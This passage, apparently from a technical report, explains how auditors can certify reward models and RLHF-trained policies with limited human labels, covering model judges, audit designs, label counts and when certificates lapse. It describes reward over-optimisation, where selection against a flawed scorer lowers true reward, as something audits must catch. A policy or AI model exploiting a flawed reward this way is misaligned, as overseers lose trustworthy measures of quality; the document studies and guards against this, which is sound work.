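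For example, a prompt has four possible responses, two in prose and two laid out as tables. Raters compare the two prose answers 5,000 times and the two tables 5,000 times, but never compare prose with a table, so connectivity is zero. The auditor knows the reward gap within each pair very precisely. But adding or subtracting 5 points from both tables' rewards wouldn't change the predicted choices in either pair, so the data don't show whether a policy that switched from prose to tables got better or worse. If raters instead compared a prose answer with a table 100 times and split almost evenly, the standard error of the gap between those two responses would be only 0.2.

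Most preference data consist of such islands, pairs of responses that are compared only with each other. As Sun and colleagues point out, a typical dataset has half as many comparisons as responses, because each response appears only once. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, which ranks whole models, had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, more than 26,000 for each. A reward model can link the islands only through features that the responses share. An auditor can reduce this reliance on shared features by using some responses in several pairs.

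Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory with a small neural network and 16 artificial items. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing pairs to improve connectivity helped only when the margins were large enough to learn from.

Wide margins make the order of responses easier to learn, but an auditor estimating a policy's value also needs pairs on which raters disagree. Best-of-N data with a large N tend to have wide margins and poor connectivity, because most preferred responses are near the top of the range.

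### Whether model judges can replace people

Language models label comparisons much more cheaply than people do. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists their systematic errors, which include favouring a response because of its position and changing their verdict with the wording of the instructions. A model's answers can also vary when it labels the same pair repeatedly. In an experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the model's probability of choosing a given response was between 20% and 80% for 43% of pairs. Averaging repeated answers reduces this noise but doesn't remove any bias.

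Agreement among judges is poor evidence that they are right. In *TaP*, model judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people, but models with similar training may share mistakes. Their agreement with people is more informative, and it ranged from about 80% to 90.33%. If two people agree 80% of the time and make random errors, a judge that always picked the better response would agree with one of them 88.7% of the time. The best judges in that sample therefore agreed with people about as often as a perfect judge would. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that language models guided by human annotators matched a carefully labelled reference set more often than either models or people working alone.

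An auditor who doesn't want to trust a judge can correct it with human labels. *Prediction-powered inference* does this by measuring the judge's bias on a small sample. For each pair, the human score is 1 if the reward model agrees with a person, and the judge's score is 1 if it agrees with the judge. The estimate is

(average judge score on many pairs) + (average of human score minus judge score on a few pairs)

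Suppose the judge's scores average 76% on 100,000 pairs. On another 1,000 pairs, the judge's scores average 75% and human scores average 70%. The judge's scores are five points too high on those 1,000 pairs, so we subtract five points from 76% and estimate that human scores would average 71%. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate, provided that both samples are random draws from the same distribution.

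The number of human labels this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the two scores. With unlimited judge labels and the best weighting of the two sources, the number of human labels needed falls by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no scores and random sampling. The table applies the paper's formula to a reward model that agrees with people on 70% of pairs, assuming the judge errs equally often whether the reward model is right or wrong.

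| Judge's agreement with people | Saving factor | Human labels for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 1 | 2,017 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 1,739 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 1,370 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 809 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 441 |

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the factor is at most two if the judge agrees with the human scores at least half the time but no more often than the tested model succeeds. In an audit of a reward model, the second condition means that the judge matches people's choices no more often than the reward model does. At least half of the failures such a judge reports are its own mistakes. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the tested model's mistakes, the limit rises to 2/ε.

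The limit of two may not apply in many audits of reward models, because a good judge can agree with people more often than a reward model that does so 70% of the time. But noise in the human labels also limits the saving. If two people agree only 80% of the time, even a judge that always knew the true order could reduce the number of labels needed in this example by a factor of only 2.1.

### Savings in recent experiments

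In tests by Dorner and colleagues on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, adding a model's judgments could not double the effective sample size unless a leading model judged a much weaker one. They report that in earlier studies the gain rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used simulated human labels to estimate how often each judge accepted right and wrong answers, then used those estimates to correct the judge's overall acceptance rate. This method needed fewer human labels than a direct audit for only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and answering model. In the best case, the direct audit needed 1.45 times as many labels. On 1,000 questions with images, the method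 saved no labels for any pair.

A judge's accuracy poorly predicted how many human labels it would save. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit. A judge that accepts almost every answer scores high accuracy when the tested model is usually right, even if the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

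These results are less discouraging for prediction-powered inference. Choi and colleagues use human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, whereas prediction-powered inference also uses them to make a direct estimate. Its best saving factor is therefore higher, though by at most 1. For Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, it would be at most 1.25, a small saving where Choi and colleagues' method gives a large loss. But by the same arithmetic, the best saving factor is at most two for 50 of the 56 combinations, including all of those with images.

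Using a judge also costs money. In the six favourable cases, it saved money only if the price of a human label was above a minimum, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the case. These tests had known correct answers and error-free human labels, so they don't show how the method works on matters of taste.

Choi and colleagues used a simpler method that needs no judge. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample, which is equivalent to saving about a fifth of the labels. An auditor could do the same with a reward model by grouping pairs by the difference between the two responses' scores.

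Judges can save more when the auditor doesn't need to estimate a rate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested how well judges find the best few items in a list. A cheap judge corrected for bias matched a leading model at lower cost up to a point, but only the leading model found all of the best items.

### What to report about the raters

An observed agreement rate of 70% means an accuracy of 75% if raters reverse 10% of labels at random, and 100% if they reverse 30%. Without information about the raters, a reader cannot tell a mediocre reward model from an excellent one. An audit report should therefore include:

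- who the raters were, how the auditor recruited them, and the exact question and instructions they received, because these determine whose preferences the number describes and in what sense
- how often two raters agreed on the same pair, and how often one rater repeated a choice, with the number of pairs behind each figure
- how many labels, pairs and raters the auditor removed and why, with agreement rates from before and after
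- separate results for groups of raters who may want different things, and for pairs on which raters were nearly evenly split
- any check for a shared bias, such as pairs that differ only in length, or pairs for which someone verified the better answer

If a model judge supplied some of the labels, the report should name the judge and its version and give the number of human labels used to correct it. It should also show how often the judge agreed with people when the reward model was right and when it was wrong. The auditor has to measure those rates on responses from the policy being audited, since a judge that is reliable on an older model's answers may be much worse on new ones. Several public datasets have more than one label per comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of them, each with about 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Such datasets can give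 an auditor a rough idea of rater noise before the audit, but the auditor needs labels from the audit's own raters to measure how noisy its result is.

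## Audit designs and what each can certify

For some claims, checking a reward model is easier than building one. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) compares how many labels the two tasks need. In its setting, a company with plenty of data proposes a model, and an outsider with little data decides whether to accept it. The outsider must almost never accept a bad model, even if the company lies.

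### Checking a model and learning one

To check that a model is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases, an external auditor needs labels for on the order of 1/ε² randomly chosen cases, however complicated the model is. Training a model that accurate takes at least on the order of d/ε labels, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models of that kind can label in every possible way. For reward models that are weighted sums of 4,096 features, d is 4,096.

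A company may instead claim that its model is close to the best of its kind. The outsider can still measure the model's error rate, but must also know the lowest error rate any such model could reach. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, an error rate of 15% could be excellent or very poor. In the wool example, 70.5% agreement with raters is better than it looks, because even the true reward would reach only 73.8%.

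Sometimes the company can prove such a claim with few labels. Suppose every candidate model picks a cut-off on a line and answers "no" below it and "yes" above it. The company shows that 10% of all cases are "yes" cases in one stretch of the line, and another 10% are "no" cases in a stretch further up. Every cut-off gets all of at least one group wrong, so no candidate has an error rate below 10%. The outsider needs only a few labels to confirm the two shares. For models with d cut-offs, the company supplies d such pairs of stretches, and the outsider can check them all together with on the order of √d labels, while learning takes on the order of d. This guarantees only that the accepted model's error rate is at most twice the lowest possible rate, plus ε.

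*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) proves that no kind of model allows a bigger saving. The outsider has to distinguish labels that follow a pattern from random ones, which requires seeing the same case twice. With d equally likely cases, that takes about √d draws. The paper also removes the factor of two for one kind of model, but its protocol requires the company to collect on the order of d² samples. Goldwasser and colleagues construct another kind of model that allows almost no saving, because checking takes as many labels as learning, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 4,096 features, a proof could at best reduce the number of labels needed from the order of 4,096 to the order of 64, and these theorems don't guarantee that much for reward models.

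All of this concerns one fixed distribution of cases, so an accepted reward model may still perform poorly on responses from a newly trained policy. Proof that the company ran its training program as promised doesn't help much either, because a correct computation on skewed data can produce a bad model. *Refereed Learning* (2025) notes that most related work verifies that a specific algorithm was run, not how well a given opaque model performs. An auditor therefore still has to buy labels, and what those labels can certify depends on the audit design.

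### A random test on a fixed distribution

The simplest design is the random test of agreement described earlier, which requires only scores. A margin of ±2 points at 95% confidence takes 2,401 labels under the normal approximation and 4,612 under Hoeffding's inequality. If the observed rate is 70.5%, the auditor can sign this sentence:

*On pairs from this source, the reward model agrees with raters from this pool between 68.5% and 72.5% of the time.*

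Choosing a better source of response pairs requires no extra labels. In the wool example, the rate is 70.5% when both responses come from the reference policy and 30% when one of them comes instead from the policy trained at β = 0.5. An auditor who can sample from both policies should test the reward model on mixed pairs, because they contain the responses that training has made common.

### Comparing deployed and reference responses directly

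Instead of testing the reward model, the auditor can test what came out of training. For each prompt, the auditor draws one response from the deployed policy and one from the reference policy, shuffles them, and asks a rater to choose. This design needs samples from both policies but no scores, features or assumptions about coverage, since the responses come from the policy under audit. The same 2,401 labels give a margin of ±2 points. An auditor who only wants to show that raters prefer the deployed policy more than half the time needs about 620 labels for an 80% chance of success if the true win rate is 55%, and about 3,860 if it is 52%. With 2,401 labels and an observed win rate of 57%, the auditor can sign:

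*On prompts like these, raters from this pool prefer the deployed policy's response to the reference policy's between 55% and 59% of the time.*

The statement covers only that policy, and a win rate above 50% does not imply a higher mean reward. Suppose the deployed policy's response has a true reward 3 higher in 60% of cases and 10 lower in the other 40%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters choose it 95% of the time in the good cases and almost never in the bad ones, so it wins 57% of comparisons. But its mean true reward is lower by 2.2, because 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2. An auditor who converted the 57% win rate directly into a reward difference would get +0.29.

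A win rate counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one. The wool example shows a mild case of this at β = 1, where the trained policy wins 51% of comparisons with the reference policy (counting identical answers as half a win) but has a slightly lower mean true reward.

Collecting more choices between the same two responses would hardly help, because raters' choices provide very little information about the size of a gap this large. If there are responses of intermediate quality, the auditor can compare neighbours and add up the gaps. A simpler way is to ask raters to score both responses from 0 to 10. The difference between the two scores lies between −10 and 10, so by Hoeffding's inequality 4,612 such pairs are enough to estimate the mean difference to within 0.4 points. The auditor then certifies a mean difference in ratings, which reflects the difference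 in true reward only to the extent that raters use the scale well.

### Repeating the comparison at several strengths

To learn what stronger optimisation would do, the auditor can repeat the comparison with responses that the reward model has selected from 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 draws. This requires samples from the reference policy and the reward model's scores for them. An auditor with access to training could instead compare policies trained at five values of β.

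For all five win rates to be within 2 points at once with 95% confidence, each interval needs 99% confidence. That takes 4,147 labels per strength under the normal approximation, or about 20,700 in all. Under Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 33,100. The auditor can then sign:

*At each of these five strengths, the rate at which raters prefer the selected response to the reference response lies within 2 points of the figure given.*

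This design takes more computing than the previous ones, since best-of-1,024 on 4,147 prompts means generating and scoring 4.2 million responses. But the auditor can draw all 1,024 responses once per prompt and take the best of the first 4, the first 16 and so on. The best of the first 64 is also the best of the first 16 a quarter of the time, and the auditor can then reuse the label if the opposing reference response stays the same. This lowers the expected total to about 16,600 labels.

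Comparing every strength with every other would take far more labels. Five strengths and the reference policy make 15 pairs, which need about 80,800 labels for the same joint guarantee. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks robot policies, addresses the quadratic growth in pairs by passing unused error allowance from one comparison to another.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) shows why the tested strengths should include the strongest the company plans to use. In one experiment, a learned scorer selected short computer programs, and the researchers ran each program to find its true reward. True reward rose until about N = 512 and had fallen sharply by N = 2,048, so an audit that stopped at N = 512 would have missed the fall. In a larger set of programs, true reward levelled off instead. A certificate for five strengths therefore doesn't cover a sixth, stronger one or, strictly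 speaking, the strengths in between.

It also holds for only one starting model. Lamparth and colleagues advise testing with at least two, and doing this at five strengths with joint confidence requires about 49,200 labels.

### Ranking policies with a flawed model

A company that has trained several policies may want to know which is best, and a reward model can rank them correctly even if its scores are very inaccurate. If it scores every response 5 points too high, each policy's mean score also rises by 5 points, so the ranking is still correct.

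Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, work out when such errors cancel. They study world models, learned simulators that predict how well a policy will control a robot or similar system. Applied to single responses, their argument bounds the error in the predicted gap between two policies by

ε₁ + ε₂ + (range of the shared error) × (distance between the policies)

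Each ε is the most that the error on one policy's responses departs from a shared pattern. The distance is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the policies give to any one set of responses. For example, if the shared error varies by 10 points and the distance is 0.3, the shared error can distort the gap by up to 3 points. Optimisation tends to raise both numbers.

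The auditor seldom knows the shared error, so Ariq and Ahmad correct the predicted gap with real trials. With K policies, up to N trials per pair and errors of at most B, the margin after n trials is

B × √(2 × ln(2K(K − 1)N/δ) / n)

For eight policies and eight trials per pair, this is 1.6 × B at 95% confidence, more than the largest error the correction is meant to catch. Reducing it to 0.1 × B takes about 3,150 trials per pair.

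Their experiments had the same problem. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated tasks, and the world model ranked the policies well, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80. Yet with eight trials, the method could certify only 13.2% of decisions on one task and none on the other. They also warn that an auditor who shortlists policies by model score can certify the winner only as the best on the shortlist.

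### A lower limit on a policy's gain

A pessimistic bound takes the estimated gain of one policy over another and subtracts a penalty for poor coverage. The auditor can use it to make a statement about mean true reward, even if the comparisons come from other policies. This requires samples from both policies and a list of features, which may be the reward model's internal features if the auditor has access to them.

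In the earlier example with quality and length, a one-sided margin of 0.1 took between 270 and 108,500 labels, depending on how much longer the policy's responses had become. The auditor can sign:

*If true reward is a weighted sum of these features and raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the deployed policy's mean true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least this amount.*

This design depends more on its assumptions than any other here, but one set of labels can serve several policies. Joint confidence for five policies named in advance takes only about twice as many labels as for one policy with the same coverage, whereas direct comparisons need a new set for each policy. An auditor who expects a series of similar policies might therefore prefer this design and use a few hundred labels on each new policy to test whether the fitted reward still predicts raters' choices.

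### Labelling only where two models disagree

After an update, the auditor usually wants to know whether the new model is worse than the old one. When both give the same answer on an input, they are equally right or wrong, so labeling that input does not help compare them. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds an audit on this fact.

The auditor can run the old and new models on unlabelled inputs to measure ρ, the share on which they disagree. The new model's error rate can exceed the old one's by at most ρ, so if ρ is reliably below the tolerance ε, the auditor can approve the update without any labels. Otherwise the auditor labels a random portion of the disagreements. If that portion is a quarter, each labelled case counts four times in the estimate of the difference in error rates.

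Take two reward models that order 5% of pairs differently, and suppose raters side with each of them half the time on those pairs. To show that the update lowers the agreement rate by less than 1 point, an auditor with a fixed sample and a one-sided 95% limit needs 68 labels on disagreements. Labelling random pairs would take 1,353. In general, the number grows like ρ²/ε² with the first method and ρ/ε² with the second, and Balachandran proves that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. The auditor can sign:

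*On inputs from this source, the new model's error rate is less than 1 point above the old model's.*

The guarantee holds whenever the auditor stops. It also holds if a poor or even hostile model judge chooses which disagreements to label, provided that every disagreement has some minimum chance of selection and the choice doesn't depend on the label. Sending a case to the raters because a user complained about it would break the second condition.

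Balachandran tested the method on updates to classifiers of text, documents and images. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of 1,672 audits of harmless updates needed no labels. In the 163 harder cases, where the models disagreed more often, the median audit needed 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for randomly chosen inputs. The method raised no false alarms and caught 651 of 660 cases where the update raised the error rate by at least 2 points.

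These tests support the saving more than the exact formula, because the number of labels grew in proportion to ρ, not ρ². The number was about 20,000 × ρ, or roughly 1,000 labels at a disagreement rate of 5%, compared with 68 in the fixed-sample calculation. The intervals are also very cautious, missing the true value in only 1 of 4,290 audits when the stated confidence allowed about 215 misses.

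#### When the labels are preferences

Balachandran excludes preference and reward losses from the main guarantee and tested no language models trained on human preferences. But one useful audit, comparing two reward models' rates of agreement with raters, still seems to meet the theorem's condition. Each model's answer is the response it scores higher, so if both models pick the same response, they get the same result from any rater, however noisy the rater is.

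Two language models, however, seldom write identical text, so ρ is close to 1 and comparing them requires a label on nearly every prompt. An auditor with both models' probabilities could link their random draws so that they write the same response as often as possible. The responses would then differ on at most 10% of prompts at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats this upper bound reaches 100%.

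Balachandran partially extends the result to losses that depend on the scores themselves. If changing a score by one unit can change the loss by at most L, the average change in loss is at most L times the average change in score. This covers some measures of calibration, but not human judgements of free text.

#### Stopping early

Auditors like to check results as labels come in, but ordinary margins of error assume a fixed sample size. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. Valid methods use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value.

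Early stopping saves labels mainly when one model is clearly better, and needs more labels than a fixed sample when the result is close. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) measures how often a model judge agrees with people on Chatbot Arena. Its method needs about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide and 1,970 for one 7 points wide, while a sample fixed in advance would need at most 385 and 784 at 95% confidence. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient ways to evaluate language models, notes that comparing two similar models may require almost the full benchmark.

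#### Labels on selected outputs

Reddy and Karmakar also tested whether it matters which programs get labelled. Their programs had four steps in a language with six instructions, and the true reward was the share of eight test cases that a program passed. They trained a simple scorer on 500 random programs, then retrained it on either more random programs or the programs it currently selected. They rated its selections relative to those of a perfect scorer, which would get 1.

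The scorer reached 0.617 with 150 labels on selected programs and 0.595 with 1,500 labels chosen at random. That gap is smaller than the difference between the two groups before they received any extra labels (0.500 and 0.531), so this experiment alone is weak evidence. In a larger and more convincing replication, 300 labels on selected programs significantly outperformed 3,000 random ones. But on real Python code, where the scorer was very poor to begin with, 240 labels on selected programs did no better than 720 random ones.

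These labels repaired a scorer, whereas an auditor's labels measure one, and for that the auditor still needs a random sample.

### The five designs compared

The label counts for the first four designs use the normal approximation at 95% confidence, one-sided for the pessimistic bound. The median of 327 for the last design was measured in Balachandran's tests.

| Design | Access | Labels | What it certifies | Main limit |
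|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test | Scores | 2,401 for ±2 points | Agreement rate on one source of pairs | Doesn't show what training will do |
| Direct comparison | Samples from both policies | 2,401 for ±2 points | Win rate of one policy | Can hide rare, large losses |
| Several strengths | Scores and reference samples, or trained policies | About 20,700 for five strengths at ±2 points | Win rate at each tested strength | Doesn't cover stronger optimisation |
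| Pessimistic bound | Features and samples from both policies | 270 to 108,500 for a margin of 0.1 in the earlier example | Minimum gain in mean true reward | Depends on the features and the Bradley-Terry formula |
| Disagreements only | Both models' answers | 0 if they rarely disagree; median 327 in harder tests | Limit on the harm from one update | Saves little when outputs are free text |

### A plan for 20,000 labels

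Suppose a company has trained a language model against a reward model to answer household questions, and wants to release it. The company may later use the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 of the model's answers to a question. The auditor has to establish whether the model is better than the reference model, whether it gives dangerous advice, and whether the selection step would undo the improvement.

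| Part of the audit | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for over-scored answers | 2,000 | Faults to fix, but no rate |
| Released model against reference model, with a choice and two ratings | 6,000 | Win rate and agreement rate to ±1.7 points, mean rating difference to ±0.14 |
| Best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 against reference model | 7,500 | Each win rate to ±2.7 points |
| Released model's answers checked for dangerous advice | 3,000 | Rate below 0.16% if the checkers find none |
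| Second labels on pairs already labelled | 1,500 | Rater agreement to ±2.5 points |

The search comes first because the company may retrain the model after seeing the faults, and the auditor shouldn't use the other 18,000 labels on a model that is about to change. None of the estimates include the search labels. The second labels don't enter the certificate either, but they let readers judge how noisy the raters were.

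The middle three parts produce seven certified figures. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the auditor allows each an error probability of 0.05/7. The margins assume a separate prompt for every comparison, and the rating margin assumes that differences between ratings have a standard deviation of 4 points. If 1,000 raters shared the 6,000 direct comparisons and outcomes from the same rater had a correlation of 0.02, the 1.7-point margin would grow to only 1.8 points.

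The 6,000 comparisons provide three results. Raters' choices give the win rate, their ratings show whether rare bad answers outweigh the wins, and the reward model's scores on the same pairs give its agreement rate at no extra labelling cost. If the released model wins 58% of comparisons and the checkers find no dangerous advice, the auditor can sign:

*On household questions like those sampled, raters prefer the released model's answers to the reference model's between 56.3% and 59.7% of the time, and fewer than 0.16% of its answers contain advice that our checkers would call dangerous.*

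Finding one dangerous answer among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers from 0.16% to 0.23%. If the checkers find none but miss a fifth of dangerous answers, the limit rises from 0.16% to 0.2%.

The audit would leave much uncertified. A topic that makes up 5% of prompts would get only 300 direct comparisons, with a margin of nearly 8 points. The limit on dangerous advice applies to ordinary answers, and under best-of-64 the audit could guarantee only a weaker limit of about 10%. The auditor could not vouch for other languages, long conversations, anything trained later against the same reward model, or hidden behaviour that only an unusual prompt would trigger. An auditor mainly concerned with future training would move labels from the direct comparison to testing more strengths and a second starting model.

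### When a certificate lapses

Further training invalidates a released model's certificate, even if the company calls the result a minor update. A new system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) or a different setting for how randomly the model chooses words can also invalidate it, because either changes the probabilities of the model's answers. The auditor should therefore record these settings along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. Replacing the reward model doesn't affect the win rate of a model already in use, but it invalidates the agreement rate and the best-of-N results.

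After a small change to the reward model, the auditor can update the agreement rate by labelling only the pairs on which the old and new versions disagree. Balachandran shows how to keep the total chance of a false verdict at 5% over an unlimited series of audits, by giving the k-th audit a share of the allowed error proportional to 1/k². By Hoeffding's formula, the tenth audit then needs about 2.1 times as many labels as the first. Ten updates that each lower agreement by just under 1 point can still lower it by almost 10 points in total, so the auditor should also compare each new version with the original.

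The certificate weakens gradually as users ask more questions of a kind that the audit didn't include. In the worst case, the released model loses every comparison on those questions, and the certified lower limit of 56.3% falls below 50% once they exceed about 11% of traffic. The company can monitor that share without labels and order a new audit before it reaches 11%. Changes in traffic can also make continuous audits less reliable. In Balachandran's simulations of sudden changes, intervals that used all past data missed the moving average in 15.6% of runs. When the intervals started afresh every 2,000 inputs, they missed it in 6.5% of those shorter periods.

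Stronger optimisation, such as a lower β, a larger N or a second round of training against the same reward model, takes the company outside the tested range. Ariq and Ahmad took ten policies for each of two tasks and trained them further against the unchanged world model. On one task, where the original policies had scored between 40 and 116, real performance fell by 22 points on average. On the other, where they had scored between 24 and 171, it fell by 29. The world model's predicted performance did not rise on average, so a company watching for suspiciously high scores might have had no warning.
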